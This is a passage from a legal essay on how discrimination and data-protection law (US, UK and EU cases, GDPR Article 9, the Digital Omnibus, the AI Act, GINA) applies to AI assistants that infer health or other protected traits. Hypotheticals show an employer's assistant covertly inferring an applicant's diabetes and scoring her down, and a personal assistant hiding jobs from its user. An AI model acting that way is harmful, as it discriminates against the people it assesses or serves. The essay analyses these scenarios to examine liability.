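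In *Raytheon Co. v. Hernandez* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a neutral policy against rehiring was a legitimate reason to reject Hernandez. The Court added in a footnote that if Bockmiller, the employee who rejected him, truly didn't know about his disability, her decision couldn't have been based on it even in part, so he couldn't have suffered disparate treatment.

This is the best American authority for an employer that wants to keep traits away from its recruiters. But the Court didn't find that Bockmiller was unaware of Hernandez's addiction. It sent the case back to the lower court, and some evidence suggested that she knew. The counsellor's letter was in the file, and the company had told a federal agency that it rejected Hernandez for his "demonstrated drug use" and the lack of evidence that he had recovered. The footnote also concerns only disparate treatment. Hernandez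 had raised disparate impact too late, but the Court confirmed that the ADA allows both kinds of claim.

Suspecting a trait is different from being unaware of it. Samantha Elauf, a Muslim, wore a headscarf to an interview at a clothes shop that banned staff from wearing "caps". The assistant manager rated her well enough to hire and told the district manager that she thought the scarf was religious. He told her not to hire Elauf. Nobody had asked Elauf about the scarf, and the company argued that it couldn't be liable without actual knowledge that she needed an exception.

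Abercrombie lost. *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Abercrombie & Fitch Stores, Inc.* (2015), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, separated motive from knowledge and held that an employer who acts to avoid accommodating a religious practice can break the law on "no more than an unsubstantiated suspicion". The Court gave the example of an employer who thinks an applicant may be an Orthodox Jew who can't work on Saturdays. The employer is liable if the applicant does need Saturdays off and the wish to avoid accommodating that need plays a part in the rejection. The Court left open whether an employer must at least suspect that a practice is religious. Justice Alito would have required the employer to know that it is.

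An assistant's guess is often far better than an unsubstantiated suspicion, so employers can't excuse themselves by saying they never confirmed it. The ruling concerned religion, though, and the Court noted that the ADA requires employers to accommodate only "known" limitations. An employer that merely suspects Ruth has diabetes may therefore have no duty to offer her breaks. But rejecting her because of that suspicion may still violate the ADA, which also covers people whom an employer regards as disabled. An applicant whom the assistant wrongly labels diabetic may have a claim for the same reason.

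### Neutral rules with a hidden purpose

Newport Beach, California, had 73 group homes for people recovering from addiction, and many residents wanted them gone. In 2008 the city passed an ordinance that stopped new ones from opening in most residential areas. On its face, the ordinance covered several kinds of group living. It did not cover holiday lets, although the city had issued more than 800 permits for them and its lawyers had warned that regulating only the recovery homes would look discriminatory.

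In *Pacific Shores Properties, LLC v. City of Newport Beach* (2013), the Ninth Circuit reversed a trial court that had thought the city's motive was irrelevant because the ordinance treated some other shared housing just as badly. The Ninth Circuit held that evidence of a discriminatory purpose and of harm was enough for a trial, even if the group homes couldn't point to anyone similar whom the city had treated better. A defendant therefore can't defeat such a claim by also harming some people outside the targeted group to look neutral.

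An employer could do something similar by asking an assistant to suggest hiring criteria that sound neutral but will keep out people with health problems. The assistant might propose marking down anyone who wants breaks at set times. Pointing out that this also excludes people on strict diets wouldn't help the employer. The request might also survive in a log, giving plaintiffs better evidence of the employer's purpose than they usually get. If the employer asks only for productive staff and the tool finds the same criterion on its own, there is no such purpose to prove.

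### European and British cases

European and British judges have put less weight on intention and more on how closely the feature corresponds to the trait. This matters because employers there can rarely justify direct discrimination but can justify indirect discrimination if they have a good enough reason.

In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre refused to hire its best candidate because she was pregnant and its insurer wouldn't cover her absence. The European Court of Justice found direct sex discrimination, even though no man had applied, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. It held that the cost to the employer did not justify the refusal.

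In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Among people aged 60 to 64, every woman therefore got in free and every man had to pay. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners and was not hostile to men, but the House of Lords held by a majority that this was direct discrimination, because Mr James would have got in free but for his sex.

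The match between stand-in and trait was looser in *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018). A Belfast bakery refused to ice a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage", and the UK Supreme Court held that this wasn't discrimination based on the customer's sexual orientation. The owners objected to the message and would have refused anyone who ordered it. Supporting gay marriage also isn't a proxy for being gay, because people of every orientation support it.

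Using a stand-in that only loosely matches a protected trait can still be direct discrimination if the trait was the reason for using it. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company put meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and at normal height elsewhere. The company said it did this because of tampering. The European court told the national court to examine why the company had singled out the district, including whether it relied on stereotypes about Roma. The woman who complained ran a shop there and wasn't Roma, but the court held that the law protected her too. That reasoning could help someone an assistant wrongly identifies as a member of a protected group.

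The court reached the opposite result in *Jyske Finans* (2017), where a Danish lender had asked a customer for extra identification because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The court said that a country of birth can't establish someone's ethnic origin by itself, because ethnicity depends on a combination of factors. An assistant is good at combining such factors. If it combined a birthplace with a surname, a language and a religious holiday, a company that acted on the result would be in a weaker legal position than the lender was.

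British law also allows a claim that largely avoids the argument about proxies. Under section 15 of the Equality Act 2010, an employer may not treat a disabled person unfavourably because of something that arises from the disability, unless it can justify doing so. Ruth would have to show that her need for breaks results from her diabetes, but not that the two are equivalent. The employer has a defence if it didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know.

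### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the best-known American case about automated hiring, Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers who rejected him. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening software without getting one. Swisher mentions that some of the rejections arrived at two in the morning.

In July 2024 a federal court in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. A software company may therefore be liable for screening it does for someone else. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

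In the most recent important ruling Swisher reports, from May 2026, the court refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. It accepted the company's account that its lawyers had selected the data and that the tests were part of their legal advice, but said Mobley might still be able to get the underlying data. Law firms now recommend that employers run such tests through their lawyers. The disparate impact claims were still pending when Swisher's essay appeared.

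Swisher lists employment gaps among the features that hiring tools use, and medical leave can create one. An applicant who claimed disparate treatment would have to show that the gap stood in for disability. *Hazen Paper* makes that difficult, because people also take time off to study or raise children. The ADA's text is more helpful for a disparate impact claim, because it covers selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people, regardless of intent.

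Swisher thinks disparate impact law handles algorithms poorly, because the plaintiff has to identify a particular practice and a tool may combine a hundred features. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that algorithms make such cases easier. When thousands of managers use their own judgement, plaintiffs struggle to show a common practice. A tool is a single practice, and an expert can run it again with altered inputs. The court in *Mobley* called Workday's system a "unified policy". Kim and Eisler think the problem for plaintiffs is a lack of data.

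They seem right about a fixed screening tool. They are less convincing about an assistant that each employer instructs differently, given how much Karvonen and Marks's results changed with the wording of the prompt. An expert could still test such an assistant, but would need the employer's actual prompts, which the company could also withhold.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Software rarely leaves evidence of intent, so claims against it depend heavily on disparate impact, and the US government has largely stopped supporting those claims. Banks, Charles and colleagues, in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, trace the change:

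- In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible".
- In December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.
- In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, called the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment unconstitutional. It also concluded that the main law on fair lending doesn't allow such claims at all.

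The housing department proposed in January 2026 to drop its disparate-impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts, as Swisher notes.

None of this repeals a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that it applies to housing. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinions don't bind judges, and Kim and Eisler point out that a later administration can overrule them. Workers can still sue. The retreat hurts most where individuals can't bring disparate impact claims themselves. Since 2001, for example, only the government has been able to bring them over race discrimination by federally funded bodies.

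Banks and colleagues worry more about the Supreme Court. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), it narrowed a voting rights law that Congress had written to cover discriminatory effects, moving it closer to requiring proof of intent. Banks and colleagues fear the Court could use similar reasoning against disparate impact elsewhere. An employer that retrains a hiring model to narrow a racial gap might then face a claim from white applicants. New Haven faced such a claim in 2009 after it discarded the results of a firefighters' exam on which white candidates had scored higher.

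The government accepts that proxies can be unlawful, but its theory depends on intent. In a July 2025 memorandum that Hellman quotes, the Justice Department told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria are unlawful if designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by a protected characteristic. The memorandum is guidance and can't change what the statutes mean. Under this approach, a college that favours particular neighbourhoods to admit more Black students uses an unlawful proxy, but a bank whose algorithm selects the same neighbourhoods on its own does not. Hellman's own test gives nearly the opposite results.

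Disability protections are safer from constitutional challenge than race protections. The argument is that the government may not make employers pay attention to race, but employers have to pay attention to disability to accommodate it, as the ADA requires. The Act also bars people from suing over discrimination for not being disabled, so an employer takes little legal risk in correcting a tool that rejects too many disabled applicants. The law is less certain outside employment. The Ninth Circuit noted in *Schmitt* that disparate impact claims may no longer be available under the older disability law that covers federally funded programmes.

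### An assistant that acts for an employer

Suppose an employer's assistant reads Ruth's application, writes in its hidden reasoning that she probably has diabetes and may be unreliable, and gives her four out of ten. A recruiter sees only the score and rejects her. The employer would cite *Raytheon* and say that the recruiter didn't know about the suspected diabetes.

When humans make the decisions, this defence has a well-known gap. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable if a prejudiced supervisor sets out to get someone fired and an unprejudiced manager fires them. The rule depends on the supervisor's intent, so it doesn't clearly extend to software. But the assistant's written reasoning looks very much like acting for a reason, and Hellman leaves room for the argument that some algorithmic processes are close enough to count. It would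 be odd if an employer escaped liability because its software, rather than an employee, made that note.

If the reasoning never mentions diabetes, Ruth would need other evidence, such as a test of whether her score recovers when an expert neutralises the model's representation of diabetes. If it does, that should persuade a court that takes the causal view of discrimination, but it might not satisfy one that requires evidence of somebody's reasons.

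The assistant might instead draw no conclusion about her health and mark her down simply for wanting breaks. Ruth could then claim disparate impact in the US, or rely on section 15 in Britain. Banks and colleagues expect employers to defend their tools as accurate, and warn that a model can produce larger disparities even as it becomes more accurate. This defence has a particular flaw in disability cases, because a tool that learned from workplaces without breaks may accurately predict that Ruth would do badly in one, even though she might do well with the breaks that the law may require.

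### An assistant that acts for its user

Discrimination law mostly regulates those who can provide or refuse something, such as employers, landlords and shops. Ruth's own assistant is unusual because it can make her miss opportunities even though it has none to offer. If it hides jobs with long shifts from her, she loses the chance to apply without any employer having rejected her.

In *Mobley*, Workday could be sued because it screened applicants for employers. A personal assistant doesn't work for the employers whose jobs it leaves out. American law also covers employment agencies, including anyone who regularly finds people opportunities to work, and a lawyer could try to argue that a job-hunting assistant is one. Britain offers a more direct route because anyone who provides a service to the public must not discriminate in how they provide it. A developer whose assistant gave worse service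 to users it took to be disabled could face a claim there. EU protection is less complete because the main directive on disability discrimination covers work but not services in general.

The law on what an employer knows also affects what an assistant should tell others. Ruth may want breaks, but her employer usually has no duty to accommodate her limitation until it knows about it. If an assistant always kept her condition private, she could lose her right to accommodation. But if it disclosed the condition without asking her, an employer could reject her because of it, and she might be unable to prove the reason. The assistant should explain both risks to her and let her decide whether to disclose.

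### Whether a wall protects an employer

A wall that keeps inferred traits away from a recruitment tool would help an employer against some claims and not others.

| Claim | Does it help that the employer didn't know? |
|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Yes, if the decision-maker had no idea |
| US disparate impact | No |
| US duty to accommodate a disability | Usually, because it covers known limitations |
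| UK and EU direct discrimination through an exact match | No |
| UK and EU indirect discrimination | No |
| UK discrimination arising from disability | Only if the employer couldn't reasonably have been expected to know |

Even against disparate treatment, the wall's protection depends on what it blocks. If it removes the sentence "applicant probably has diabetes" but lets the four notes through, the recruiter doesn't see the inference, but the score still includes the proxy. If it lets through only evidence about the job, such as Ruth's qualifications and experience, the tool has little to infer her health from. Employers could say "we don't use health data" in either case. To tell the two apart, someone would have to change the notes and check whether Ruth's score changes.

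Under the British test, a tribunal might well think that an employer could reasonably have been expected to know what its own assistant had inferred, even if the employer hid the inference from its recruiters. The tribunal might be more sympathetic if the assistant had never made the inference. This gives employers in Britain a legal reason to prevent the inference rather than just hide it.

The employer's reason for building the wall also matters. If its managers learn that the tool rejects most disabled applicants and respond by making sure nobody can see who is disabled, a court applying the reasoning in *Pacific Shores* could treat the wall as evidence of their intent. An employer with better motives would hide traits from decision-makers but let a separate auditor compare the results for disabled and non-disabled applicants. The recruiter could then truthfully say she didn't know about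 Ruth's diabetes, and the company would still find out if its tool was turning away people like Ruth.

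## Laws that regulate the inference itself

Ruth usually has a discrimination claim only after someone has treated her worse. Some laws apply earlier, when a company collects or infers information about her health, even if it never acts on that information. The EU has the broadest such rule, and American law has several narrower ones.

### Special category data

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the processing of special category data. The ban covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. Age and sex aren't on the list, so only the ordinary rules on personal data apply when an assistant guesses Ruth's age.

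Under those ordinary rules, a company can often rely on its contract with the user, or on a legitimate interest of its own that the user's interests don't outweigh. Neither is enough for special category data. The ten exceptions in Article 9 include explicit consent, medical care, scientific research and data that the person has manifestly made public. Another exception protects people's vital interests, but only when they are physically or legally unable to consent. It wouldn't cover the warning about Ruth's fasting plan, because the assistant could ask her.

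For a personal assistant, that mostly leaves explicit consent, which has to be specific and informed. Turning on a memory feature advertised as making answers more helpful is unlikely to be enough. Anthropic's opt-in for sensitive topics comes closer to meeting that standard, though it covers only what Claude saves. Ruth also can't consent on behalf of her mother, whose illnesses may come up in many of Ruth's emails.

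### Evidence that reveals a trait indirectly

Three rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union have extended Article 9 to data that reveals a trait only by inference. The first case came from Lithuania. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that people who received public funds there had to file declarations of interest, which named their "spouse, cohabitee or partner" and were published online. The authorities penalised someone known as OT for not filing one. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court held that publishing a partner's name counts as processing special category data, because readers can infer the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

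Article 9 refers to data "revealing" political opinions but to data "concerning" health and sexual orientation, which could mean that only direct statements count for the second group. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court rejected this reading because it would protect some sensitive traits less than others and wouldn't fit the rest of the GDPR.

The second case, *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), began when Germany's competition authority ordered Meta to stop combining users' Facebook accounts with data about their visits to other websites and apps without their consent. A visit to a gay dating site or a political party's page can reveal a person's sexual orientation or political views. The Court held that linking such visits to an account can be processing of special category data, whether or not the information is correct and whether or not Meta was trying to obtain it.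 It also held that visiting a site doesn't count as making the information public. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban on processing special category data applies to the whole set.

The third case concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued because the pharmacist hadn't obtained customers' consent to process health data. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought the orders weren't health data, since people also buy medicine for relatives or to stock a cupboard. Noerr's *CJEU tightens data protection requirements for online shops* summarises his view that an inference about health needs a minimum degree of certainty before Article 9 applies.

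In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court disagreed, even for medicines that need no prescription. It held that it was enough that someone could infer the customer's health "by means of a mental combination or deduction", as quoted in Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR* notes that the Court required only a certain degree of probability that the medicine was for the customer. An order for somebody else can also count if it identifies that person, for example as a family member.

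The Court didn't put a figure on that probability. In all three cases, one fact was almost enough to reveal the trait. But on the invented figures used earlier, Ruth's cooler bag raises the probability of type 1 diabetes only to 2.5%, and it would be strange to call that health data. Her four notes together raise it to 64%, so they look much more like the pharmacy order. If the notes count as health data, the company is processing health data as soon as it stores them, even if the assistant never combines them.

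The test also depends on what someone could deduce, and language models can deduce more than most people. On this reading, a company's old files could become special category data just because a better model came out.

### Inferences that leave no record

If the assistant infers Ruth's diabetes while writing a reply and keeps nothing, it may still have processed her data under the GDPR. The regulation defines processing as any operation on personal data, including consulting and using it, and sets no minimum duration. An English case, *Bridges* (2019), supports reading that definition literally. South Wales Police had scanned faces in crowds and almost immediately discarded the data of anyone who didn't match a watchlist. The High Court held that the police had still processed the sensitive data of everyone they scanned, although no officer saw most of it.

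A developer could try to distinguish that case by arguing that the police software deliberately computed a measurement of each face, while a trip planner may represent diabetes only as a shift in activations that nobody can easily read. None of the three European rulings settles whether such a shift is information about Ruth's health. That question may matter less if her four notes are already special category data, because the model then processes that data by reading them, whatever it infers.

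The developer can't rely on the fact that nobody wanted to know about her health, because the Court ruled in Meta's case that the ban doesn't depend on the company's aim. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes a narrower view. Its guidance on special category data covers an inference that is reasonably certain, but covers an educated guess only if the organisation means to treat someone differently because of it. UK courts don't have to follow EU rulings made after 2020, so the two approaches could continue to differ, and a 64% guess might count as health data in Ireland but not in the UK.

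A developer's intentions don't reliably predict what its assistant will do. A shop that scores its customers for pregnancy plainly intends to find out who is pregnant, but a general assistant may infer the same thing without its developer intending it. A January 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) listed the unintended use or inference of special category data among the risks.

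### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data and AI. An early draft would have limited most of the special categories to data that directly reveals a trait, which would have undone much of the Court's case law. The final proposal dropped that change, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*.

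The Commission instead proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the exception was meant to solve the problem that any vast collection of training text will include some sensitive information, so a strict reading of Article 9 would make large-scale training permanently unlawful.

The exception comes with conditions, which appear in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). A company would have to:

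1. take appropriate measures to avoid collecting special category data;
2. remove any that it nevertheless finds in its training data or its model;
3. if removal would take disproportionate effort, stop the data from shaping outputs or reaching third parties.

The third condition in effect replaces a ban on holding the data with limits on use and disclosure.

The exception would be of little use to a company whose assistant uses information about Ruth's diabetes to plan her trips, because the explanatory text says it shouldn't apply where the sensitive data is necessary for the purpose of the processing. To personalise answers around an illness, a company would still need explicit consent or another existing exception.

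To find notes that together reveal an illness, a company has to infer the illness, as a memory filter does. A company that doesn't search will find fewer notes to remove, but it might then struggle to show that its measures were appropriate.

Governments negotiated over the proposal in the Council of the EU for most of 2026. In April, according to the Council's *Explanatory Note* (2026), the country chairing the talks suggested limiting the exception to sensitive data that a company processes incidentally and residually. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the May draft also excluded data collected through prompts from the exception. That exclusion would greatly affect assistants if the final law includes it, because almost all the information Ruth's assistant has about her came from prompts.

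The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The table draws on the account by Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*.

| Issue | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as personal data | Depends on whether the company holding the data can identify the person | Definition unchanged, with a new article on data that has had identifying details replaced |
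| Sensitive data in AI | Allowed if the company tries to avoid it and removes what it finds | Allowed only as an incidental leftover, with a duty to delete it or contain it |
| Legitimate interest as a basis for AI | Yes, with an unconditional right to object | Yes, with the GDPR's existing right to object |

The first row also affects health data. The dentists' association CED (2026) pointed out that if data isn't personal for a particular company, it can't be health data for that company either. The Commission's definition could therefore have put some medical records outside Article 9 without any change to the article's text.

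The third row has drawn the most criticism. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), says companies could use practically any personal data they hold as long as it's in the context of AI, and calls this "digital expropriation". Cornelißen reads the text as still requiring companies to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. Even on noyb's reading, a legitimate interest doesn't lift the separate ban on health data.

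Others object to having a special rule for AI at all. In comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia warned that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. That seems right, since a clinic with leftover sensitive data in an ordinary database couldn't use the exception, while a company with the same data in a model could. But the practical case for the exception is that deleting a fact from a trained model is harder than deleting a row from a database.

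None of this is law yet, so as of December 2026, Article 9 and the Court's broad reading of it still apply in full. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate only after that. According to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), the two members leading Parliament's work, Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla, had more than 1,500 amendments to get through. Kaljurand says she won't compromise on data protection, while Salla wants real deregulation.

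### The AI Act

The part of the package that amends the EU's AI Act has moved much faster. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reported the last vote in July, and the amendment took effect that month. It doesn't change the GDPR's definition of special category data.

The AI Act contains the clearest European ban on drawing an inference. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data here means data from the technical analysis of someone's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice. The Act exempts some labelling of datasets and some police work.

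The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, and its list of traits leaves out health and disability. It could apply to an assistant that guesses a user's religion from their voice, but not to one that guesses it from their chats. It also wouldn't stop software from inferring Parkinson's disease from a shaking mouse cursor, though Article 9 of the GDPR would still apply.

The Act also allows some processing of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, which would help auditors of recruitment tools. It originally gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, and only where the processing was strictly necessary. Providers had to show that other data, such as synthetic data, wouldn't work, and had to delete the sensitive data once they had corrected the bias.

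The Commission wanted to extend the permission to more companies and loosen the test. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that negotiators restored the strict necessity test. Kaljurand had questioned the proposed change at a hearing covered in IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, saying it implied that AI systems need fewer safeguards than other data processing.

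A strict test is a reasonable condition for this permission. It allows a company to measure bias with volunteers who have stated their disability. Inferring the traits of every applicant would be much harder to justify if volunteers were available.

### American limits on asking

The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts what employers may find out as well as what they may do. Before making a job offer, an employer may not ask whether an applicant has a disability or require a medical examination, but it may ask whether the applicant can do the job. After a conditional offer, it may require an examination if it requires one of everyone entering the same kind of job. Questions to current employees about disability must be job-related and consistent with business necessity.

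An assistant that reads Ruth's application asks her nothing, so it may not be making an inquiry. It is easier to argue that some tools conduct medical examinations. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a company gave employees who wanted promotion a long personality test that psychologists also use to diagnose mental illness. The company said it was interested only in traits suited to the job. A federal appeals court held that the test was still a medical examination, because it was designed partly to reveal mental illness and could hurt the prospects of employees who had one.

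That reasoning would cover a tool built to detect depression from video interviews, whatever the employer called it. It applies less clearly to a general language model, which isn't designed to reveal illness. In 2022, the federal agency that enforces the Act published guidance on AI hiring tools, including when using them amounts to an unlawful medical inquiry. The agency removed the guidance from its website in January 2025.

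The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) goes further, because it generally forbids employers to request, require or buy genetic information about their workers, including their family medical history. Under the regulations, searching for someone online in a way that is likely to turn up such information can count as a request. An employer whose assistant searched Ruth's public posts and found that her mother had Huntington's disease might therefore break the law before anyone made a decision. The law makes an exception for information an employer comes across inadvertently. Ruth's own diabetes isn't genetic information, because she already has the condition.

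An employer can violate GINA without seeking information about anyone's health. In *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics* (2015), a warehouse company tested two workers' DNA to find out which employee kept leaving faeces around the building. Neither worker's DNA matched. The company argued that the test had revealed nothing about disease, but the court held that the employer had unlawfully requested genetic information.

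### Health data inferred from other data

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, explicitly regulates inference. It protects information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future health, including information a company derives from non-health data by means such as machine learning, and it defines "collect" to include inferring. A company may collect such data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as needed to provide something the consumer requested. Sharing the data generally requires separate consent, and selling it requires a signed authorisation. Consumers can sue companies that violate the Act.

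According to the state's attorney general, a record that someone bought toiletries isn't normally health data, but a pregnancy prediction score that a shop calculates from a customer's purchases is. The law therefore covers the kind of prediction Target made.

So a note about Ruth's cooler bag could stay an ordinary note until the company uses it to link her to a condition. The company could then argue that the assistant needed the inference to provide the trip she asked for. That argument is weak if a request for a fridge would have worked just as well. The Act doesn't protect people acting in an employment context, so she couldn't rely on it against her employer.

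California's law also depends on purpose. Residents can tell a business to limit how it uses their sensitive information only if the business collects that information to infer characteristics about them.

### Too much or too little

A law on inferences needs a defined trigger. It could apply when data explicitly includes a trait, when someone could deduce a trait from the data, or when a company sets out to find the trait. These triggers give different results for Ruth's memory file.

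| Trigger | The cooler bag alone | All four notes | A saved line giving a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data states the trait | No | No | Yes |
| Someone could deduce the trait | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| The company sets out to find the trait | Only if it tries to | Only if it tries to | Unclear if nobody planned it |

Under the first, an employer can reject people with Ruth's combination of habits as long as nobody writes down what the habits mean. The second, roughly the Court of Justice's approach, covers that employer but also a travel app that remembers mealtimes, which is the overreach that Solove criticises. If every such app needed explicit consent, users would get so many requests that they would stop reading them. If regulators instead ignored most violations, companies would have to guess which ones regulators cared about.

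The Advocate General's minimum degree of certainty has a serious gap, although it looks like a sensible compromise. A threshold high enough to exclude the cooler bag could also exclude the alerts in the earlier screening example, which were mostly wrong but still valuable to an insurer. Nobody can calculate Ruth's probability with much confidence either.

The third trigger is the most promising way to regulate companies that deliberately score people, but the weakest way to regulate assistants. Lawmakers could fix this by treating a conclusion as the company's own once its assistant saves it or acts on it, even if no one planned the inference. A developer could then keep Ruth's note about the cooler bag without special permission, but would need her consent before its assistant saved a diagnosis.
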